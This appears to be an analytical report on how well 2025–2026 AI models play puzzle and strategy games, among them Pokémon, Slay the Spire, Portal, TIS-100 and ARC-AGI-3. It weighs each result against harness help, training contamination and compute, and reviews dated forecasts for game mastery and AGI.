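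A second private test suggests broader improvement. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, derekjames reports that Opus 5 solved a ten-room text adventure he had written, with three keys to find and a room that rotates when the player turns a crank. It is only one game, and he had been publishing articles about it since April.

Kamradt is right that a single game proves little, but the gap across all of Witness is harder to dismiss. The most likely explanation is that Opus 5 became somewhat better at unfamiliar puzzles in general and much better at ones like ARC-AGI-3's. The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference, because a small improvement can be enough for a model to finish the late levels, which count for most of the score.

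None of this settles the question for Astra, which scores much higher but appears to have no published Witness score. A model that has practised on thousands of small grid games could score 99.9% on new ones and still do badly at a different kind of game. Cotra and Erdil cared about transfer between different kinds of games. Epoch AI based its benchmark *Mystery Game Puzzles* on a variant of a well-known game, and tries to prevent models from practising for it by not revealing which game it is.

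### Are these hard puzzle games?

If they are, the strong form of the forecast has already failed. Astra finished unfamiliar games without instructions, and at maximum effort it usually needed fewer actions than people do, yet few would say that superintelligence had already arrived. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is even AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated in September that the games, unlike the real world, are tightly limited, with fixed rules and definite goals.

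The games make the player discover the rules. In this respect they are a better proxy for *The Witness* than *Baba Is You* is, because an AI model can't have read about them.

The games are much shorter, though. The designers aimed for games that a person could finish within about 20 minutes, and most take only a few. Compaction evidently preserved enough for Astra to finish a short game, but this doesn't show how much it would preserve over the hundreds of panels in *The Witness*. Models also receive the grid as text, so they don't have to look around for clues.

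The larger difference is that the designers returned a game to its developer if fewer than two of about ten ordinary people could finish it in a short session. That was sensible for a benchmark meant to be easy for humans, but it excludes the kind of puzzle that makes *Stephen's Sausage Roll* famous, which a determined player may think about for days. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that AI can discover the rules of a small game, but weak evidence that it can find an insight that escapes most people.

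A closer test would be a new game by a designer of hard puzzles, at least ten hours long and kept private until the models had played it. ARC Prize's selection rules would have excluded such a game.

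## Pokémon and Slay the Spire

The long commercial games *Pokémon Red* (1996) and *Slay the Spire* test memory and persistence better than the short games in ARC-AGI-3 do, although neither is mainly a puzzle game. In *Pokémon Red*, the player explores a region, trains a team of creatures, wins eight gym badges and then fights a final series of battles. Losing a battle takes away only a little money and time, so the player can nearly always carry on. *Slay the Spire* is a card game in which a single defeat ends the run.

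### How Claude plays Pokémon

David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon, which began streaming in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A program takes a screenshot of the game, reads facts such as the player's money and badges from the game's memory, and sends both to Claude. Claude chooses an action, usually which buttons to press, and the program carries it out and takes another screenshot. Each pass through this loop is one step.

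A full game takes tens of thousands of steps, far more than fit in Claude's context window (the text and images it can consider at once). The program therefore periodically replaces older history with a summary, and Claude keeps notes in files that remain available afterwards. Claude loses any older information that is in neither the summary nor the notes. Early versions of the program also had a navigation tool and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's notes.

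In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey said he wanted to see how Claude handled work over a very long period. It did badly at first. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a technical guide to the project, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three of the eight badges in roughly 35,000 actions.

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged Claude's play worse than a six-year-old's. One reader objected that at eight or nine they could not leave the first room, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to exit. The objection matters for later claims about children because nobody seems to have measured how well they play.

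### How the harness helped Gemini

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a near-identical version of the game, in May 2025. It had a stronger harness, with a map, data on which squares were walkable, and separately prompted agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. The boulder puzzles resemble Sokoban, so Gemini had specialised help with the part of the game most relevant to this report.

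Gemini later won with less and less help. By around March 2026 it had finished with a harness comparable to Claude's, though it could still write Python scripts to find its way. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps to finish the game and its predecessor o3 needed 18,184. Step counts can't rank these models against Claude, because a step in one harness may cover far more button presses than a step in another. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argues that Claude's runs are a better test of the underlying model because their harness gave less help.

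### Where persistence ran out

The most detailed account of Claude's later runs is *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), which Julian Bradshaw edited and posted for a friend who had followed the stream. Claude Opus 4.5 played for about 29,000 steps before getting stuck in Silph Co., an office building, where it spent another 50,000. It needed a key card lying on the floor, but it had come to treat items on the ground as worthless, so it kept ignoring the card.

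Opus 4.5 then spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. It couldn't work out which switch did what, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes, which misled it later. It needed about 200,000 steps in total to reach Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. Opus 4.6 got there in about 30,000 steps, but was then stuck there for months.

Victory Road has several puzzles in which the player pushes a boulder onto a floor switch. Opus 4.6 solved one by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for that. Bradshaw's friend blames the model's vision, since it didn't seem to see the switches. A viewer who commented on the account disagrees, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed an odd-looking tile, and sometimes guessed that it was a switch, but then dismissed it as decoration. At one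 point it had a note describing what the switches looked like, but it deleted the note while tidying its files.

The viewer's explanation is more convincing for Opus 4.6, because a model that can describe a tile has seen it. Trying the one square that looks different is an elementary step when looking for a place to put a boulder, and months of persistence didn't make up for the model's failure to do so. Poor memory made things worse, since the model had to rediscover the same clue.

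Memory did improve between models. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*, cites Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, a list of lessons from its failures, and three badges.

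### The two wins of 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it recorded its solutions to the boulder puzzles well enough to repeat them quickly when it had to. It also abandoned failing plans sooner, which helped inside a puzzle but wasted time elsewhere, such as when it left a dark tunnel to fetch a lighting ability it didn't need. Even with the switch in its notes and screenshots, it took nearly a day to work out that it had to keep pushing one boulder left.

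The harness had changed as well. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and queue more button presses in one step, but it no longer had the critic or some earlier hints about what was on screen. Luck also played a part, because Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier models had used that ability to escape from caves, which undid their own progress.

In her August review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says Opus 4.7's winning run took about 112,000 steps over several months. This is probably a mix-up, because both the number and the "multi-month" description match the viewers' account of Opus 4.5's time in the Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.7 did win, but the step count is unreliable.

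In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. The only source for the run's length is Cotra, who puts it at about 50 hours. Anthropic's announcement, as Hu quotes it, doesn't include the time, and Hu found no published cost, step count or number of attempts.

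Hu tried to reproduce the beginning of the run with a harness of about 800 lines. The model received a screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. At the run's average speed, that took about six hours, and eight badges at the same pace would take about 48. This makes 50 hours believable, but the stretches between later badges are longer and include the places where earlier models got stuck.

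(Hu's own projection for a whole game is less reliable. It compares a 25-hour human playthrough with the 19 minutes that the game's clock advanced in 2,000 turns. That ratio implies about 158,000 turns, rather than Hu's "tens of thousands". The clock reading is also hard to reconcile with a game that supposedly kept running for nearly seven hours.)

### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra had registered two forecasts about games on 14 January 2026, both for the end of the year:

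| Forecast | Probability | Her verdict on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Win *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player with 50 hours of play | 20% | Not yet met |

The Pokémon forecast ruled out special training for the game and any harness that gave more help than Claude's. Fable's harness, as Anthropic describes it, gave much less help. It is not known whether Anthropic trained its models on Pokémon. One reader of the viewers' account suspected it had, given the publicity, and another replied that the gradual improvement from model to model looked like ordinary progress. That reply is reasonable for Opus 4.7, which was only somewhat better than Opus 4.6 overall and not better at everything.

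Her verdict also depends on how long a ten-year-old takes. If Hu's figure of 25 hours is right for a typical player, Fable took about twice as long. Cotra thinks Fable's time wasn't far from a child's, but says it looks considerably more efficient when compared by computation instead of hours.

### Does the comparison by computing power hold?

Cotra's figures for the brain and the model allow the model 2,500 tokens for every second that a child plays. If the child plays for 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds, the model can process

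180,000 × 2,500 = 450 million tokens

before it counts as the less efficient learner.

Cotra doesn't give a token count for either winning run. If Opus 4.7 did take 112,000 steps, it could have processed about 4,000 new tokens per step without exceeding the child's 50 hours, so the doubtful step count affects the result.

Hu's logs allow a rough check on the early part of the game. A typical turn added about 1,070 new input tokens and reused the stored processing of about 18,700 others. Over 2,000 turns, the new input comes to about 2.1 million tokens. Each reply was limited to 8,192 tokens, so new input and replies together would come to about 18.5 million if every reply had reached the limit. The table converts these totals into hours of a child's play, using Cotra's estimate for the brain and two lower ones.

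| Brain's operations per second | New input only | Every reply at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Cotra) | 14 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10^14 | 2.4 hours | 21 hours |
| 10^13 | 24 hours | 206 hours |

These rough figures leave out the summaries and the smaller amount of computation needed to reuse stored tokens. If a child needs two hours to get as far as Hu's run did, Fable matches or beats the child under Cotra's estimate of how much computation the brain uses. If the brain uses a tenth of that estimate, Fable probably loses, and at a hundredth it loses badly. Nobody knows the right figure well enough to rely on the comparison.

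The calculation counts only computation during play, while much of what the model knows about Pokémon comes from training. A better estimate of the brain's computation wouldn't solve this larger problem. Someone who memorised a walkthrough last year would also finish with less thought than a newcomer. One could include the child's whole life, about 3 × 10^23 operations over ten years, and the model's training, but neither total would show how much went into learning Pokémon.

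Comparing computation rather than clock time is useful because it excludes the time a model's harness spends waiting for screenshots and replies, which can make the model look slow. But it measures how much computation a model needs to finish, while Cotra wants to know whether an agent can experiment and improve over several hours. A model could finish with little computation without improving at all. To measure learning, researchers would have to compare its early and late play on problems of similar difficulty.

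### Slay the Spire

A memorised route is useless in *Slay the Spire* because every run is different. The player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. The choice of a card, path or purchase can decide a battle much later. Winning unlocks harder settings called Ascensions, each of which adds a handicap to the previous ones. In the sequel, Ascension 10 ends with two bosses in a row.

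Human players win 16% of their runs at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2, according to its developers. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports this figure, along with an assessment in which frontier models won no games in five set-ups. A project called AgenticSTS did better by discarding the chat log and building each prompt from fixed instructions, the current state, relevant rules, summaries of earlier runs and a library of tactical advice.

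The agent won three of ten runs without its memory layers and six of ten with the tactical library. The Decoder takes this as evidence that memory is more of a problem than the model itself, but the sample is too small to establish that. If the library made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 18% of the time.

Cotra didn't count AgenticSTS towards her forecast because its harness was highly optimised for the game. By her count, it also lost all 21 of its runs at Ascension 2. The Decoder describes set-ups reaching Ascension 6 to 8, which is hard to reconcile with that record unless they were different versions. Cotra had heard that Epoch AI had better results on the first *Slay the Spire*, but understood they were still far below top human play.

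Epoch published its benchmark, SpireClimb, on 14 October. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Their study covers both games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the 90% figure is for *Slay the Spire* at base difficulty, and that the best models had struggled to beat the game six months earlier.

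This is a large improvement in a game where mistakes are hard to recover from, and it weakens the claim that language models can't sustain a strategy over hundreds of decisions. The 90% rate at the easiest setting is also far above the average player's 16% in the sequel, though that average includes beginners and the two rates may come from different games.

It doesn't settle Cotra's forecast. The 20% would have to come from the sequel, in a generic harness, from a model that hadn't read guides to it and had practised for about as long as the human. It would also have to be comparable to a top player's win rate after 50 hours, which nobody seems to have measured. Baalorlord's *Ironclad victory!* records a streamer's fourth straight win at Ascension 10 with one character. A player who wins 20% of the time would win four in a row only once in 625 attempts. But streaks get noticed because they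 are unusual, and Baalorlord may have had far more than 50 hours of practice. Randall's *After close to 140 hours with it* reports beating Ascension 10 with all but two characters, but we can't infer much from that about how often he lost. A top player with 50 hours probably wins more than 20% of runs at Ascension 10, so the forecast had probably not been met by October.

Bad luck can't explain the models' low win rate at the hardest setting, because specialised programs do far better there. AlphaDefect wins 80% of its runs at Ascension 10 in the sequel, according to AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*. It uses a separate neural network for each character and learned from 14.2 billion decisions. For the first game, GIGAZINE's *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達* describes a hobbyist's program, Amber Eye, that reached 90% at the highest difficulty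 after 13.8 million games. At an hour a game, a person would need nearly 1,600 years of nonstop play to match that. Neither program learns nearly as fast as Cotra's forecast requires.

### What the models had already read

Models were clearly trained on guides to Pokémon. Bradshaw's friend noticed that the first Gemini run got further than an early Claude model simply because it recalled where to leave one of the cities. The models seemed to have learned the plot and the rough positions of important items, but little about how to solve individual puzzles, which may be why they got stuck where they did. A walkthrough can include the instruction to cross Victory Road without listing every boulder push.

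Hu found the same pattern in Fable's reasoning. The model wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", and a shopkeeper handed it over 141 turns later. Hu had told the model to ignore what it remembered about Pokémon, but an instruction can't remove those memories. Fable's notes were full of English place names even though Hu was running the game in Chinese.

As a control, Hu ran the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, which is set in another region. In 763 turns and three attempts, Fable never got across one of the first routes. In *FireRed*, it had crossed its first route both ways and delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu concludes that the model plays well where its memory is detailed. That is plausible, but Fable could also have failed in *Crystal* because it missed a single hard-to-spot gap in a ledge, and Hu tried each game under only one set of conditions. An altered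 version of *FireRed* with a different map, which Hu plans to use next, would be a cleaner test.

Cotra chose *Slay the Spire 2* partly because there was less for models to memorise. It entered early access in March 2026, two months after her forecast, so a model trained before then can't have read players' guides to the released game. Such a model could still have learned a great deal from guides to the first game. Players publish more advice about the sequel each month, and later models can train on it, so a win in December would be weaker evidence of learning than the same win in April.

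Updates can make part of the game new to models again. The developers have since added a sixth character, and a model trained before that update could play the character without having read about it. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* takes another approach, using a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. As of July, models had barely improved at that game with practice, so the long Pokémon runs don't prove that models had learned to learn.

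## Portal and TIS-100

*Portal* (2007) and *TIS-100* (2015) consist almost entirely of puzzles, while Pokémon and *Slay the Spire* contain few real ones. In the autumn of 2026, general models did well at both puzzle games.

In Valve's *Portal*, the player walks through a series of test chambers with a gun that makes two linked openings, called portals. Anything that enters one comes out of the other at the same speed. To cross a pit too wide to jump, the player might put one portal on the floor of the pit and the other high on the wall behind, then jump in. The fall builds speed, and the player flies out of the wall and over the pit. Portals only stick to certain surfaces, so the player also has to look around for somewhere to put them.

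### Portal in 24 hours

A developer known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play *Portal*. *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) gives the details from the project's public notes. The run began at 5 p.m. San Francisco time on 4 September and reached the credits 23 hours and 43 minutes later. CozyBlaze told Astra to finish the game. Astra had no walkthrough, hints, web search, or general shell or browser tools. The only later instruction was to let the credits play.

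The run was a loop:

1. The game pauses, and Astra receives a screenshot 360 pixels high, the character's coordinates and the camera angle.
2. Astra writes a plan, such as how far to turn, how long to walk and when to fire a portal. A plan can have up to 1,000 steps and last about 99 seconds.
3. The game runs while a modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program for pausing *Portal*, carries out the plan.
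4. The game pauses again, and Astra sees where it ended up.

Astra made 3,336 tool calls, or one every 26 seconds on average. The technology site tbreak puts active play at roughly two hours, so the game ran for only about two seconds per call. The edited video leaves out the pauses, which makes Astra look much faster than it was. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra finaliza el videojuego Portal de principio a fin* (2026) compares its quick, exact movements to those of an aimbot, a program that aims for the player in shooting games.

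The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's prices for developers. Infobae reports that CozyBlaze had to pay this amount, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that a $200 subscription covered the run.

### What the pausing and coordinates removed

Pausing the game removed the time pressure on Astra's thinking. *Portal* has moving platforms, doors that close again, turrets that shoot on sight and a final fight against a countdown. A human has to think while the game runs, but Astra could study a turret for ten minutes without being shot. It still had to predict what would happen while its plan ran, because it couldn't react until the next pause.

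The coordinates and camera angle removed much of the work of judging distances, which a human has to do by eye. Suppose Astra stands at (0, 0), facing along the first axis, and would have to turn 45° left to centre a panel on the screen. If it walks 100 units forward and the panel is then 90° to its left, the panel must be at (100, 100), and Astra can calculate the exact turn needed to hit it from anywhere in the room. Nobody has shown that Astra worked this way, but the data would have allowed it. Astra could also compare its coordinates with earlier ones to avoid getting lost, as humans easily do.

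Astra still had to recognise doors, buttons and portal surfaces in small screenshots, and work out or remember what to do with them. The run is therefore much better evidence about *The Witness* than the *Baba Is You* results are, because the models in those tests received the whole board as text. But the coordinates would disqualify the run under rules like vjeux's for *Gambonanza*.

It is hard to say how much the help mattered without rerunning Astra unaided in the same chambers. The effect could be large, as the effect of harness settings was on ARC-AGI-3.

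### A game with nineteen years of walkthroughs

*Portal* was probably familiar to Astra, although Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes it as an "unfamiliar 3D environment". Players have been publishing guides, videos and transcripts of the game since 2007. Astra could have learned solutions from these in training, even though web search was switched off.

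A remembered solution wouldn't have been enough to finish the game. A guide might tell the player to put a portal on the far wall and jump, but Astra would still have had to find the wall, aim, and notice if it missed. However, memory could have supplied the insight, which is what makes a puzzle hard for most people. (In Pokémon, by contrast, Claude's memory was little help with individual puzzles.)

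CozyBlaze has published cleaned logs of the session, so someone could check whether Astra ever described a room before seeing it. A more reliable test would use chambers made by fans after the model's training, with the same controls and physics but no published solutions.

### Why CozyBlaze doesn't call it a benchmark

According to Tom's Hardware, CozyBlaze says that many problems remain and that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark. That seems right, because it was a single run, with no other model or human playing under the same conditions. The setup also changed partway through, when OpenAI's service ran short of capacity and CozyBlaze resumed the session in a faster mode. The press reports don't mention how many earlier attempts failed. The claim that nobody intervened comes from CozyBlaze, so Stegmüller's *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt* reports the finish as the developer's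 claim.

Notebookcheck's claim that Astra is far better than other models at this kind of spatial reasoning also has no basis, because nobody appears to have published a run of any other model with CozyBlaze's harness. Astra soon lost its lead on ARC-AGI-3. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at over 97%.

The controller is public and comes with instructions for Windows, but there seems to be no news coverage of replications, failed runs, or runs without the pausing or coordinates. Failures are much less likely than successes to attract coverage, so some may have gone unreported.

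### How TIS-100 works

In *TIS-100*, by the studio Zachtronics, the player programs an imaginary computer instead of exploring. The computer has twelve processors, called nodes, in three rows of four. Each node holds up to 15 lines of code and has two registers, which store one number each. A node does arithmetic in its main register, ACC, but has no instruction for multiplying. The other register only keeps a number for later. A node can pass a number to a neighbour, but it has to wait until the neighbour takes it.

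In a made-up puzzle, numbers enter at the top of a column of three nodes and must leave at the bottom multiplied by four. The top node could do all the arithmetic:

```
MOV UP ACC
ADD ACC
ADD ACC
MOV ACC DOWN
```

The first line moves a number from above into ACC. Each `ADD ACC` doubles the number by adding the register to itself, and the last line passes the result down. The node then returns to the first line. The other two nodes need only one line each, `MOV UP DOWN`, to pass the number along.

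The game scores a working solution by cycles (clock ticks), nodes and instructions, and lower is better for all three. In the top node, the first three lines take one cycle each. The last takes two, because the node below reads the number a cycle after the top node makes it available. So the column produces a number every five cycles.

The player can speed this up by moving one `ADD ACC` into the middle node. The top and middle nodes then run the same three lines:

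```
MOV UP ACC
ADD ACC
MOV ACC DOWN
```

Each of these nodes takes four cycles, and they work at the same time, so the column now produces a number every four cycles. But it needs one more instruction in total:

| Version | Cycles for 100 numbers | Nodes | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both additions in one node | about 500 | 3 | 6 |
| One addition in each of two nodes | about 400 | 3 | 7 |

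Neither version is better on every score. Players have spent a decade looking for solutions that make such trade-offs and submitting them to a public leaderboard. It records the best known ones for each puzzle, which make up the puzzle's frontier.

### Sixteen models against the leaderboard

On 3 November, Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) reported results for 16 language models on the game's 47 puzzles and eight more from community tournaments. The models received the game and its manual, but not the leaderboard. Each had one scored attempt at each puzzle, in which it had to find a working program and then keep improving it. Attempts were limited to 10 minutes for the 19 easy puzzles, 30 for the 17 medium ones and 45 for the 19 hard ones. The limits for all 55 puzzles add up to about 26 hours.

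These are the results for the ten highest-ranked models. Record proximity measures how close a model came to the players' records, where 100 means matching them.

| Model | Puzzles solved, of 55 | Puzzles with new frontier points | Record proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 (100%) | 11 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 (100%) | 11 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 (98%) | 8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 (96%) | 7 | 69.9 |
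| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54 (98%) | 6 | 75.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 (95%) | 5 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 (95%) | 2 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53 (96%) | 1 | 66.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 49 (89%) | 1 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45 (82%) | 1 | 53.7 |

GLM-5.3 also found new points on one puzzle, and the other five models found none.

A new frontier point is a solution that no player's solution ties or beats on all three scores. If the leaderboard for the made-up puzzle held only the two versions above, a program with 450 cycles, 3 nodes and 7 instructions wouldn't count, because the second version is faster and no bigger. One with 350 cycles, 4 nodes and 9 instructions would count. Wincon compared the models' programs with a copy of the leaderboard from 15 October. It also required the programs to pass 100,000 tests, so it's very unlikely that one counted just because it worked on a few convenient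 inputs.

The models found 133 new points on 18 puzzles, 72 of them by Opus 5.5. These shouldn't be counted as 133 separate wins over the players, because one program can produce several slightly different trade-offs, and players chasing the lowest number of cycles may not bother to submit the ones in between. The three outright cycle records are more impressive, because those programs ran faster than any that players had submitted. No model found anything new on the other 37 of the 55 puzzles, and even the best models fell well short of the players' records on average.

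Wincon couldn't establish which of the top two, Opus 5.5 and Astra, was better. Opus 5.5 found more points than Astra's 32, but Astra had a slightly higher record proximity, by a margin small enough to be chance. Solving puzzles and optimising the solutions were also somewhat different skills. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved one more puzzle than Fable 5.1 but found new points on far fewer.

Within days, players had improved most of the models' programs. The programs evidently contained ideas worth using, but they also left a good deal of room for improvement. The contest wasn't fair, though, because the players could start from the models' finished programs, while the models had at most 45 minutes per puzzle and couldn't see the players' best scores.

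Contamination is a smaller worry here than with *Portal*, at least for the new points. A model may have read solutions to the puzzles during training, but if its program beats every entry on the leaderboard, it didn't copy that program from there. It could still have combined tricks it had read about, as human players do. Contamination is a bigger worry for the solve rates, because a model could produce an ordinary working solution from memory.

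### Exploring a room and writing a program

In *TIS-100*, the player knows exactly what the problem is. They can see the inputs and the required outputs, read the instructions in a manual, and run a program immediately to see whether it works. In *Portal*, the player has to find out what the problem is, starting with where the exit is and what the buttons do. A misjudged distance can also cause the same failure as a bad idea, so the player may need several attempts to tell which one to fix.

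*TIS-100* is much closer than *Portal* to what AI companies train their models to do. Cotra's narrow AI researchers would presumably be good at it too, so the result doesn't count against her argument. Astra's success at *Portal* is harder to attribute to programming skill alone, although the coordinates turned some of the spatial problems into arithmetic.

How well a model does at a programming puzzle may depend on the puzzle's form. In *Opus Magnum*, another Zachtronics game, the player programs mechanical arms to assemble molecules on a board, so the parts have to fit together in space. Backlist links to a mid-2026 post reporting that Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly at the game's campaign puzzles and lost to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a GLM model. This is only one post about an older model, but it suggests that being good at ordinary code isn't always enough.

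### Do these results count as mastery?

The *TIS-100* result comes closer. Opus 5.5 and Astra solved every puzzle in the game, including the tournament puzzles, on the first scored attempt. They took at most 26 hours, which is probably similar to a skilled player's time. Reading the manual isn't outside help, because human players get the same one. *TIS-100* is also hard enough that many people give up on it. This would be a good example of AI mastering a hard puzzle game if the game didn't have to be unseen, unless mastery also requires matching the players' records.

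*Portal* is a weaker case. Astra reached the ending, but it used coordinates that human players don't normally see and took far longer than the afternoon or so a person might need. It compares better on computation. The run used about 434.8 million tokens, but more than 426.4 million were stored input that the model reused, leaving about 8.4 million new ones. By Cotra's figures for the brain and the model, those new tokens took as much computation as 56 minutes of a child's play. If the brain uses a tenth as much computation as she assumes, the equivalent is a little over nine hours. *Portal* also may not be hard in the sense used here, because it introduces its ideas one at a time and most people who keep going probably finish it.

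Astra did well at both Portal and TIS-100, and it also finished nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. No single model had previously done so well at three such different kinds of puzzle game. Neither the Portal result nor the TIS-100 result alone shows that a model can play games in general, since each covers a single game that was on sale long before the models existed.

But Astra played each game through different software. People can play both *Portal* and *TIS-100* with the same screen, keyboard and mouse, without being told their coordinates. A demonstration would be more convincing if one model used the same simple controls to play new *Portal* chambers and a programming game with an instruction set it had never seen.

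## Dated forecasts for game playing and for AGI

Few forecasters have tried to predict when AI will master a hard puzzle game it hasn't seen before. Most game forecasts are about something broader or easier, such as playing a random game passably. There are many more forecasts for AGI, but their definitions of AGI differ a lot.

### Random computer games in 2028

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted in 2018 that AI would beat humans at "progressively more complicated games", as he recalled in *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023*. His Manifold question for 2028 is about breadth instead. It resolves yes if an AI meets these conditions:

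- It can succeed at a wide variety of computer games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators.
- Its programmers need only days, not months, to connect it to a game.
- Without practising, it plays at least as well as an amateur who hasn't practised either.
- It improves no more than about ten times as slowly as the amateur.
- It manages all this in more than half of the games.

If a person needs three hours to learn to land a plane in a flight simulator, for example, the AI may take about thirty.

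At the end of January 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of superintelligence arriving first at 65%. That fell to 57% by December, 51% by 8 March 2026 and 47% by 19 April. A copy of the question from 10 June, on a list of Alexander's questions headed *Manifold Creator*, shows 43%.

The approaching deadline could explain most of why the price fell while AI was getting better at games. If traders had thought success equally likely in each remaining month until the end of 2028, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to about 50% by June. All these prices predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so traders would probably put the chance above 43% now.

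The criteria don't specify whether the game keeps running while the AI thinks. One commenter on Manifold wants real-time play, including multiplayer games against people. Another isn't worried about AI's planning ability in 2028, but thinks slow responses are one of the most likely reasons it would fail at some types of games.

Traders also disagree about the harness. One asked whether it was allowed to give the AI a list of enemy coordinates instead of the picture a player sees. Astra's run through *Portal* used both pauses and coordinates, so it is good evidence for a yes only if the rules are read leniently. In another exchange on Manifold, a trader suggested that a language model could write a simple bot to play a shooter and improve the code in the background, but someone objected that this might break the rule against practice.

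Even "more than half" is unclear. A trader guessed that about half the games on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, are visual novels with no real gameplay. If that is right and the sample comes from Steam, an AI that can read text and click would nearly meet the threshold. "Amateur" could mean a seven-year-old or an adult who has spent thousands of hours on similar games.

None of the conditions requires finishing a hard puzzle game, and an AI that could finish every hard puzzle game might still fail the conditions because it was too slow for shooters. The chance that AI masters hard puzzle games by 2028 could therefore be higher or lower than 43%.

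### Steam games, board games and two puzzle games

Around 2020, a forecaster used Elicit, a tool for drawing probability distributions, to estimate when an AI would be able to play a representative sample of Steam games about as well as a casual player trying each one for the first time. The games couldn't appear in the AI's training data. The forecaster was very uncertain about the date but bounded it by AGI timelines. This makes sense if an AGI could play the games, because game playing then can't arrive later than AGI.

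Another forecaster replied with a 38% chance by the end of 2026 and a median of about 2040. The forecaster gave the most weight to a simple model of computing power. The model assumed that success was equally likely to come at any of the next 18 tenfold increases in computing power, and that three to five of those increases would happen within five years. Four out of 18 is about 22%, close to the forecaster's rounded figure of 20%.

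This calculation isn't specific to games and would give much the same answer for AGI. If a forecaster uses one model of computing power to date both events, the two dates will move together. By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have demonstrated the Steam player.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked his readers a similar question about board games in *You should forecast the future of AI*. The AI receives the rules of an arbitrary family game, a video feed from a player's seat and audio of the conversation at the table. It has to play about as well as someone who has played the game for several hours without studying strategy. It can't have trained on the game beforehand, and it fails if it makes obviously illegal or nonsensical moves.

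A copy of the question, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual*, stood at 51% for 2027 and 77% for 2030 in August 2025, when only six people had traded on it. Because the AI receives the rules, success would show that it can apply a description to a new problem, which is what Carlini wanted to measure. It would not show that the AI can discover rules.

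In October 2025, the 18 forecasters on the Metaculus question *AI agents vs Portal 2* (2024) gave a median date of July 2029 for an AI agent to win *Portal 2* on its first run. They put a quarter of the probability before March 2027 and a quarter after April 2033. Astra finished the original *Portal* less than a year after that forecast, so 2029 looks rather late, even allowing for the help Astra got.

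The other game is *The Talos Principle*, a first-person puzzle game. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) listed a related question about this game with a median forecast of July 2036. The question requires an AI to reach the main ending without being explicitly told that this is the goal. Only seven people contributed to the median, which had been December 2033 a month earlier. The condition about the goal may make the date later, since an AI able to finish the game could still stop somewhere else.

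### Definitions of AGI that include a game

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. In July 2026, their median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

For Metaculus to count an AI as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of a school exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other things. In the game, the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps, with long stretches between rewards. The AI must explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen image and the standard controls. Metaculus does not appear to have dropped this requirement.

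By definition, therefore, weakly general AI can't arrive before an AI has learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, however good AI becomes at science. AI could still master harder games later, because a system could explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* and be unable to finish *The Witness*.

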